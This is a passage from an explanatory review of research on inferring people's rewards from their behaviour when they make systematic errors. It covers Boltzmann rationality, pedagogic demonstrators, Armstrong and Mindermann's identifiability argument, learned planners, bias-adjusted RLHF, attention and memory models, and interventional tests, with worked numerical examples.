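where the KL divergence is averaged over the states the person visits and calculated at her true reward. The constant c comes from an assumption called strong log-concavity. As the reward parameters change, the log-probability of each action must curve downwards at a rate of at least c.

With unlimited data, the observer chooses θ̃, the reward that best explains her behaviour under his model. The KL divergence limits how much better θ̃ can fit than θ*, and the curvature means that rewards far from θ̃ must fit much worse than it does, so θ* can't be far from θ̃.

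For example, suppose the motorway is better by 2.94 units of reward, and a Boltzmann model with β = 1 predicts that the commuter takes it on 95% of mornings. She actually takes it on 90%, so the observer infers a difference of 2.20, which gives a squared error of 0.56. The KL divergence is 0.021. Between these two rewards c is at least 0.0475, so the bound, 2/c times the KL divergence, is 0.87. If the candidate rewards include one under which she takes the motorway 99.9% of the time, 2/c rises from 42 to about 2,000, and the bound becomes much weaker.

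The assumption can also fail in simple tasks. Hong and colleagues describe a three-by-three grid in which going up is best if a reward parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. A person who goes up could have either a low or a high value of the parameter, and a slight change in the model can switch the estimate from one to the other. The bound also assumes that only one reward fits the behaviour, which excludes potential shaping, which the negative theorems about discount factors rely on.

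In simulations on three small grids and Lunar Lander, small errors in the model of the demonstrator led to small errors in the inferred reward. The demonstrators in the grids underestimated the chance of slipping or discounted future rewards too heavily, and those in Lunar Lander had wrong beliefs about thrust or too little training. In every task, the observer had to infer only one number, such as the position of the landing pad, so there were few ways for the inferred reward to be badly wrong.

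The researchers also collected Lunar Lander demonstrations from ten people, who tended to crash before they had moved far enough sideways. They trained one policy to imitate all ten and treated it as the true human policy. As they mixed more of this policy into the observer's model, the reward error fell. This is an easy kind of improvement, because each step brings the model closer to the true policy in every situation at once. A researcher who corrects one bias but leaves others in place can't be sure that the model will improve in every situation.

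### Doing the task or teaching it

An observer can also misjudge whether the demonstrator is trying to teach. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) compares a literal observer, who assumes that the demonstrator is just doing the task, with a pedagogic observer, who assumes that the demonstrator is choosing demonstrations to inform the observer.

In one example, a robot has to infer from a person's path whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is, someone who is just walking takes the grass or the pavement with equal probability, while someone who is teaching the robot always takes the grass. If it isn't, both take the pavement. The robot starts with even odds and sees a person on the pavement. A literal robot, which assumes she is just walking, concludes that the grass is off limits with probability two-thirds. A pedagogic robot, which assumes she is teaching, is certain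 of it. If she was teaching, the literal robot is right but less confident than it should be. If she was just walking and the grass was allowed, the pedagogic robot is certain and wrong.

Milli and Dragan prove that, on average, a literal observer learning from a teacher does at least as well as a pedagogic observer learning from someone who is just doing the task. When the person is just doing the task, the literal observer does at least as well as the pedagogic one because he has the right model. The literal observer also does at least as well with a teacher as with someone just doing the task, provided that the teaching doesn't backfire.

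The proof's prediction held for the demonstrations that 60 people gave in Ho and colleagues' experiment with coloured tiles. The literal observer, which assumed Boltzmann rationality over Q*, had to identify which of eight rewards was the true one. It did significantly better with people who were teaching than the pedagogic observer did with people who weren't. More surprisingly, it also did slightly better than the pedagogic observer with people who were teaching, although that difference wasn't significant.

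One reason is that not everyone who was asked to teach behaved like the model of a teacher, which fit only 70% of them better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated such a mixture, the pedagogic observer's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%, and the literal observer's hardly changed. But the pedagogic observer was still more accurate, so people must also depart from the model in other ways.

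A mixed model that predicted people much better didn't improve the pedagogic observer's inferences. Milli and Dragan give a small example in which the model that predicts behaviour better leads to a less accurate inference about the reward. Three recordings come from people with reward A and six from people with reward B, and a third of the recordings in each group are ambiguous. With even prior odds, a model that has the correct ambiguous share for each group gives A and B equal probability when the behaviour is ambiguous. A model with the same prior that wrongly puts the B group's share at two-thirds gives B a probability of two-thirds, which happens to be right because two of the three ambiguous recordings come from that group.

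In that example, however, the worse predictor gives the right answer only because its error offsets a wrong prior. With prior odds of two to one for B, the accurate model also gives the right answer. The warning is more convincing when both models are wrong, since one may predict better only because it captures details unrelated to the reward.

### Errors that spread out and errors that point one way

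Chan and colleagues' results for the Boltzmann rule look much worse than Ghosal and colleagues', partly because the two groups tested it differently. In the random MDPs, Chan and colleagues fixed β at 10, and most of their demonstrators erred without any added noise. The study also used log loss, which heavily penalizes the false confidence that too high a β produces. Ghosal and colleagues fitted β to demonstrators who had Boltzmann noise as well as a bias, and measured how well the resulting plans worked.

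The difference also depends on the kind of error. A tuned noise model often suffices when errors are spread over many actions and the best action remains the most common, as with clumsy controls or mild discounting. It fails when an error consistently leads people away from the best action. The person who never considers the reward at the top of the grid will walk to the bottom every time, and no value of β can make that path evidence for her real preference. Teaching also departs from the model, but it does less harm because the teachers' detours still avoided the dangerous tiles.

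The worst-case theorems show greater possible harm than most of these experiments did because the theorems cover every possible reward function, while the experiments used a few simple ones with one to four unknown parameters.

Only three of the five studies used human demonstrations. These came from 77 people in all, including 60 from an earlier experiment whose data Milli and Dragan used. In all three studies, the researchers told people what to aim for, which let them check the inferred reward. None of the five studies therefore measured how well an observer recovers what people want for themselves.

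## Can a person's errors be learned together with their preferences?

An observer who distrusts the Boltzmann rule could try to use the same record of a person's behaviour to learn both how she chooses and what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone can't determine both. They describe a person as a pair: a reward R and a planner p that turns any reward into a policy. The planner is the true model of how she chooses, including all her skill and errors. They assume that the observer already knows exactly what she would do in every situation, so he would learn nothing from watching her further, but he still has to work out which pair produced the behaviour.

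If the commuter cares only about time, the motorway is worth −24 to her and the river road −30, so a rational planner picks the motorway. If she instead enjoys every minute on the road, the values are 24 and 30, but a perverse planner that always does the worst thing for its reward also picks the motorway. Both versions of her take the side streets at a jammed interchange, and both respond in the same way if the traffic changes or a road closes. An assistant that believed she enjoyed driving would send her on the longest drive it could find.

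In the Boltzmann rule, this ambiguity is in the sign of β. Reversing the signs of both β and the reward leaves their product, and therefore every choice probability, unchanged. IRL methods avoid the problem by assuming that β is positive, but records of people's choices cannot confirm this assumption.

Any reward can also fit the person's behaviour if it is paired with a planner that ignores the reward and produces exactly what she does. The observer therefore can't use Bayes' rule to infer her reward without a prior over planners. Without that prior, whatever an assistant does, its loss is at least half the largest possible loss under some reward that fits her behaviour. Observing her in more environments doesn't help, although it can reduce the ambiguity that remains when the behavioural model is known.

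### Does simplicity pick the right pair?

The perverse commuter seems contrived, so one could prefer the simplest pair of planner and reward that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the pair. Running the planner on the reward gives the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. Three pairs come close to that minimum, because a program can build each from the policy in a few extra lines.

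| Planner | Reward | Implication for the commuter |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and does what she does | Zero everywhere | She wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing what she does, 0 for anything else | She never makes a mistake |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing what she does, 0 for anything else | Everything she does is a mistake |

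A description of a person's preferences and errors that we would accept as fair is probably longer than the simplest one that fits their behavior, since it has to specify each bias and how strong it is in each situation. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full description would have to include that difference, as well as a judgment about what counts as rational, which varies between cultures and even within one person.

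This last step is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann defend with mostly qualitative arguments. Complexity also depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the right pair is a single symbol. The reversed pair is harder to dismiss because, in any ordinary language, putting a minus sign in front of the planner and the reward adds almost nothing to the program. We therefore can't use simplicity to distinguish the commuter who likes short drives from the perverse one who likes long drives.

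### Which assumptions break the tie?

Assuming that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want rules out the reversed pair. This is a weak assumption, and few would dispute it for driving to work. Another common assumption is that the reward depends on only a few outcomes, such as minutes on the road and minutes by the river. This rules out a reward for doing whatever she does anyway.

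These assumptions still don't determine how to interpret a particular odd choice. If the commuter takes the slower river road on a quarter of mornings, she may be making a mistake or she may like the view, and both explanations fit a sensible person with ordinary wants. Armstrong and Mindermann's result therefore shows that the observer needs something besides the log to identify which choices are errors, not that preferences can't be learned from people who make errors. They point out that people judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time and often agree, so people must share assumptions about what counts as an error, which the paper calls normative assumptions.

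Asking her doesn't avoid the problem entirely. In the formal argument, what she says is one more action, and it is evidence of what she wants only if the observer assumes that people mostly mean what they say. Looking inside her head has a similar limit, which Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate with a poker game. Alice has a full house that only one of Bob's 990 possible hands would beat, but Bob has been playing very confidently. She calls his bet, either because she wants money and thinks from the odds that she is ahead, or because she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win and thinks from his confidence that she is behind. Calling is rational in both cases given what she believes, even though the two rewards are exact opposites.

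An observer who could read the procedure behind Alice's call would see whether it used the cards or Bob's manner. If he had to read it from a human brain, he would first need to know which brain activity represents the cards. He could also wait for a hand in which Alice knows what Bob holds, but this works only if he assumes that she acts sensibly on that knowledge.

### Building in a particular error

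The most direct approach is to include the suspected error in the behavioural model and infer its strength along with the reward. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman did this for false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015). They modelled the person as a program that simulates its own future choices, then used Bayes' rule to infer which preferences, beliefs and discounting would make the program act as the person did.

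Suppose a salad is worth 7 to someone and a doughnut 4, and she multiplies the value of a reward *t* steps away by 1/(1 + *t*). One branch of a doughnut shop is two steps from her home. The salad café is four steps away in the other direction, and she would pass a second doughnut branch three steps along the way. At home, the salad has a discounted value of 7/5 = 1.4 and the nearest doughnut 4/3 = 1.33, so she sets off for the café. At the door of the second branch, the doughnut's value is 4 and the salad's is 7/2 = 3.5, so she goes in if she is naive about her discounting.

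What she ate would suggest that she prefers doughnuts, but her route is evidence against that. Someone who had wanted a doughnut from the start, and discounted exponentially, would have gone to the nearer branch. If another street of the same length avoids the second branch, a sophisticated person takes it and gets her salad, and that choice is also hard to explain unless she expects to be tempted. The evidence for an error is therefore a plan that she began and then abandoned, or steps that she took to protect the plan. This inference assumes that both branches are equally good, because the same walk would reveal a preference if the second one had better coffee.

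We can tell a false belief from a preference by watching what a person does after learning the truth. If a commuter starts taking the river road once she learns that the roadworks there have ended, she was avoiding it because of a mistaken belief, since the news would give her no reason to switch if she disliked the road.

Evans and colleagues showed that their program could infer preferences, false beliefs and inconsistency together from short sequences of actions. The demonstrators were constructed examples, and the human participants only interpreted choices like these, which they explained by similar errors. The results therefore show that the inference works and that people reason about each other in a similar way, but not how accurately the program would recover a real person's preferences. The program can also find only the errors its designers included.

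### Learning the planner from data

A neural network could in principle learn errors that nobody has named. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), Shah and colleagues trained a network to imitate the demonstrator's planning while also inferring her reward. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, the approach used two assumptions to choose among the possible pairs of planner and reward. One is that the observer knows the reward in some tasks and can learn the planner directly from them. The other is that the planner is close to noisily rational, so training starts with a noisily rational planner and adapts the network to fit the behaviour.

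The first assumption gives the observer real evidence. Suppose a driver is told to arrive as early as possible and still takes a slower route past the station on 30% of trips. The observer attributes this to habit, since she had no reason to choose that route. If she also takes it on 30% of her own commutes, with the same journey times, habit alone explains her choices. If she takes it on 80%, her odds of taking it are 9.3 times higher, and with β = 0.49 per minute the observer infers that something along the route is worth ln(9.3)/0.49, or 4.6 minutes, to her.

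This works only if her habits are the same in both settings. If she concentrates harder during the test, and would go past the station out of habit alone on half of her ordinary trips, the right figure is 2.8 minutes. Fitting a single β in a calibration phase carries the same risk, but a flexible planner carries over many more habits.

Starting with a near-rational planner provides no evidence to separate a person's errors from their preferences. If a driver always goes past the station, the network can fit this by changing either the planner or the reward. When the planner starts out sensible, changing the reward may be easier, and the network then learns a consistent error as a preference.

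In tests with simulated demonstrators, learning the planner could lead to better inferences than assuming the wrong one, but the network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and the lost accuracy outweighed the benefit. Shah and colleagues concluded that observers still need a middle ground between flexible learning and relying on what researchers already know about human biases.

### A separate β for each place

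A smaller change keeps the Boltzmann rule but lets β vary. Lerner makes it a function of the state, so that

P(ξ) ∝ exp(Σ_s β(s) R(s)),

where the sum runs over the states in the trajectory. One person's choices determine only the product β(s)R(s), so Lerner uses several people who share a reward but differ in where they are careless.

Differences between people can help separate errors from preferences, but they don't reveal difficulties that everyone shares. If a confusing interchange cuts every driver's β to a third, they will still all seem to care less about time there. To rule out that interpretation, the observer has to restrict how β and the reward can vary, for instance by requiring minutes to count equally everywhere. Lerner restricts both to weighted sums of features, but the formula still allows the reversed pair, in which everyone's β is negative and the shared reward has the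 opposite sign.

The evidence so far is slight. Lerner planned a comparison using recordings of 88 Overcooked players but didn't run it, and reports only that the method seemed to recover the parameters of simulated agents in a small grid.

### Asking about what she neglected

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives each feature its own rationality parameter, β_i. Someone showing a robot how to carry coffee might keep the cup upright in all five demonstrations but pass a laptop at distances of 10, 40, 25, 55 and 20 centimetres. They may not care about the laptop, or they may have been too busy with the cup to think about it. The laptop feature's reward weight θ_i is near zero in the first case and its β_i is near zero in the second, but the demonstrations look the same.

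The robot uses the variation to decide what to ask about. It first simulates many demonstrators who either pursue or ignore each feature, to estimate how much variation to expect in each case. A language model supplies a prior over which features matter for the task. The robot then names the features the demonstrator seems to have neglected and asks her to demonstrate again with those in mind. When it fits the reward, it gives less weight to what the first demonstrations showed about those features.

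Here, a change in behaviour once she pays attention is evidence of inattention rather than indifference. If she now keeps well clear of the laptop, the earlier variation was probably due to inattention. Merker and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot arm and with people teaching a real one. They report that targeted questions recovered rewards significantly better than random questions or further unguided demonstrations.

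The robot could still mistake two kinds of error for preferences. A person who doesn't care about the laptop may avoid it because the robot's question suggests that she should. And if someone always passes 10 centimetres from the laptop because that is the easiest way to move her arm, her movements vary little, so the robot is likely to treat her awkward reach as a preference and not ask about it.

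### Discounting suspicious answers

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, vary β from one comparison to the next in reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare pairs of answers from a language model, and a reward fitted to their choices guides the model's training. One of their examples is a well-known question about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Most people say that she is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

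A second language model acts as judge and estimates the probability D that bias influenced the choice. The method then sets

β = 1 / (1 + exp(k(D − c))),

where c is the threshold for suspicion and k determines how sharply β falls around it. Suppose three of four people choose the wrong answer. With β = 1, the fitted reward for that answer is ln 3, or 1.1, higher than for the right one. If the judge gives D = 0.9 for the wrong choices and 0.1 for the right one, with k = 10 and c = 0.5, the corresponding values of β are 0.018 and 0.98. The right answer now comes out 3.6 higher, although most people rejected it.

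Horter and colleagues used one dataset of 205 questions and another of 30,000 test cases. They simulated the human choices by marking the biased answer as preferred, usually three times out of four. Language models trained with the adjusted β chose unbiased answers more often, and the researchers report no loss of performance on unrelated tasks.

The judge's task is legitimate here because these questions have better and worse answers regardless of who is asked. With matters of taste, the judge would be deciding what people ought to want. Someone who turns down a good bet because she values certainty may look just like someone with a bias against losses, and the method would discount both people's answers. The judge also needs outside correction. For the larger dataset, the researchers used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find where the judge's scores pointed the wrong way, and reversed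 them.

### Forgetting and not noticing

Cognitive models go further than a variable β by describing the limit that causes the error. In *More Than Irrational* (2026), Zhu, Katt and Kaski model a person who acts sensibly on what she remembers but forgets some of what she has seen. Their simulated agents must look at an object in one room, then walk to whichever end of a corridor holds a matching one. At every step, the agent forgets each sighting of the object with probability θ. With θ = 0.4, a single sighting has an 8% chance of lasting five steps.

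An agent with perfect memory looks once and walks to the correct end. When its forgetfulness, θ, is 0.4, it learns to look for longer. At 0.7 it goes back to check, and at 1 it guesses without visiting the room to look. An observer can estimate θ by simulating many possible states of the agent's memory and giving more weight to those that predict its actions. With this method, the observer could recover θ accurately within 100 steps.

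He also knew the reward, which was necessary in this task because an agent that skips the room may have no memory, or may not care which end it reaches. Going back to check is better evidence because it suggests that the agent wants the right end and has forgotten which one it is.

In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) model drivers who plan using only some of the objects on the road. A driver is more likely to attend to an object if ignoring it would greatly reduce her reward, and attending to each object takes one unit of effort. She may also be biased towards or against noticing certain things, such as ice. The observer knows the rewards and infers these biases from her driving.

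An observer can detect a driver's bias only if it changes what she notices. Suppose the penalty for overlooking a traffic cone is 10 points and the effort of attending to it takes away 1, so that attending gains her 9. A bias of −10 then reduces the chance that she notices the cone to 27%, while a bias of +10 makes it nearly certain. If the penalty for overlooking a parked car is 100 points, she notices it almost every time with either bias. In a test with 1,000 simulated drivers and 125 trajectories from each, Banerjee and colleagues recovered biases about cones more accurately than biases about parked cars. They then applied the method to artificial drivers in traffic scenes recorded on real roads.

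If an observer doesn't know a driver's rewards and sees her cross ice, the observer can't tell from that alone whether she was inattentive or didn't mind skidding. Her behaviour elsewhere could help distinguish these explanations. If she avoids every other way of losing control of the car, inattention becomes the better explanation, provided that she dislikes a skid for the same reasons wherever it happens.

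### Inferring a reward and a planning depth from real people

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) use human demonstrations to infer both the reward and how far ahead people look. Their method, an extension of adversarial IRL, trains several policies on the same reward. Each policy adds up rewards explicitly over a different number of steps and uses a learned estimate for all later rewards. Another network learns how to mix these policies in each state, so the model can represent a person who looks further ahead on an empty road than in heavy traffic.

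We can distinguish a person's errors from her preferences if we assume that her reward stays the same however far ahead she looks. For example, a pedestrian who walks into the path of a car may not mind being hit, or she may mind but look only two steps ahead. In the first case she keeps walking as the car gets close, and in the second she jumps back at the last moment. A single reward with a short planning depth explains both her first step and her jump. To explain them with far-sighted planning, we would need an odd reward that makes near misses attractive.

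The researchers used recordings of 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 overtaking on a simulated motorway. In traffic scenes held out of training, they counted how often the person took the action to which the model gave the highest probability. This share was 64.7% for pedestrians, up from 54.9% under standard adversarial IRL, and 71.8% for drivers, up from 62.9%.

These gains are sizeable, but they measure how well the model predicts actions, and a mixture of several policies can fit behaviour more flexibly than one policy, whatever the mixture represents. The inferred depth did correlate with people's self-reported anxiety and motor impulsivity, which gives it some support from outside the task. However, Kim and colleagues chose how long to train the mixing network partly by how reliable it made their measures of depth.

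The inferred reward was consistent with the one from standard adversarial IRL, so most of the improvement seems to have come from the model of planning. Modeling a person's errors better can therefore improve predictions without changing what we infer she wants.

### Testing a person instead of watching her

*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines when an observer could discover a person's bias by changing what happens to them. In its simulations, the observer sees only the choices of users who repeatedly pick among options with unknown success rates. The users choose by Thompson sampling, which means drawing a plausible success rate for each option from their current beliefs and taking the option with the highest draw.

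Suppose two options succeed 80% and 50% of the time, but the user overlooks 10% of successes and mistakes 30% of failures for successes. To her, the rates appear to be 78% and 60%. An unbiased user whose options really succeed at those rates would behave the same way, so an observer can't tell the two users apart, however many choices they make. Biechy and colleagues prove this for any fixed misperception of this kind. In simulations with up to 800 choices per user, their classifiers did no better than chance.

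In this example the bias does little harm, since the better option still looks better. But if she recognises only 20% of successes and mistakes 80% of failures for successes, the success rates appear to be 32% and 50%, and she comes to favour the worse option. The observer faces a version of the perverse commuter problem, because an honest user would make the same choices in a world where that option really is better.

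An observer can detect confirmation bias because it grows with confidence. In the paper's model, the more a user expects an option to succeed, the less likely she is to register a failure, so she can stay with a poor option forever. In one simulation with four options, biased users lost 17 times as much as unbiased ones over 1,000 choices. To expose the bias, the observer makes the user's favourite option fail repeatedly. Suppose her past experience amounts to five successes in six tries, so she expects a success rate of 5/6. After 16 failures, an unbiased user expects success only 5 times in 22 and switches to another option, while a strongly biased user barely notices the failures and stays.

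With these settings, 16 rounds were enough to separate the two types almost completely when the observer could force users to keep choosing the option, and 27 were enough when users were free to leave. But the bias was extreme, since a user with that experience would register her first failure fewer than three times in 10,000. Weaker biases are harder to detect. The test can also miss a fixed bias entirely, for example when a user overlooks some successes but recognises every failure, because forced failures look the same to her as to anyone else. It is still unknown whether watching alone could reveal confirmation bias.

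Biechy and colleagues don't propose using the test on people as it stands. They say that 16 failures in a row would be far too disruptive, that nobody should fabricate outcomes, and that any real test would need consent and low stakes. The result may also reflect a preference rather than an error. A person may stay with a failing restaurant out of loyalty to its owner, but the model's users care only about success, so the model counts that loyalty as bias.

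An observer who intervenes sees more behaviour, but he still needs assumptions to explain it. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument holds even if he knows how the commuter would respond to every possible test, because the perverse commuter with the reversed reward would respond in the same way. If he assumes that she is broadly sensible, though, even a mild test can be useful. He could show her a live map on which the river road is open. If she switches to it, she was probably avoiding roadworks that no longer existed. If she stays on the motorway, she may prefer it or may not trust the map, and he would learn more from which road she chooses after driving the river road once herself.
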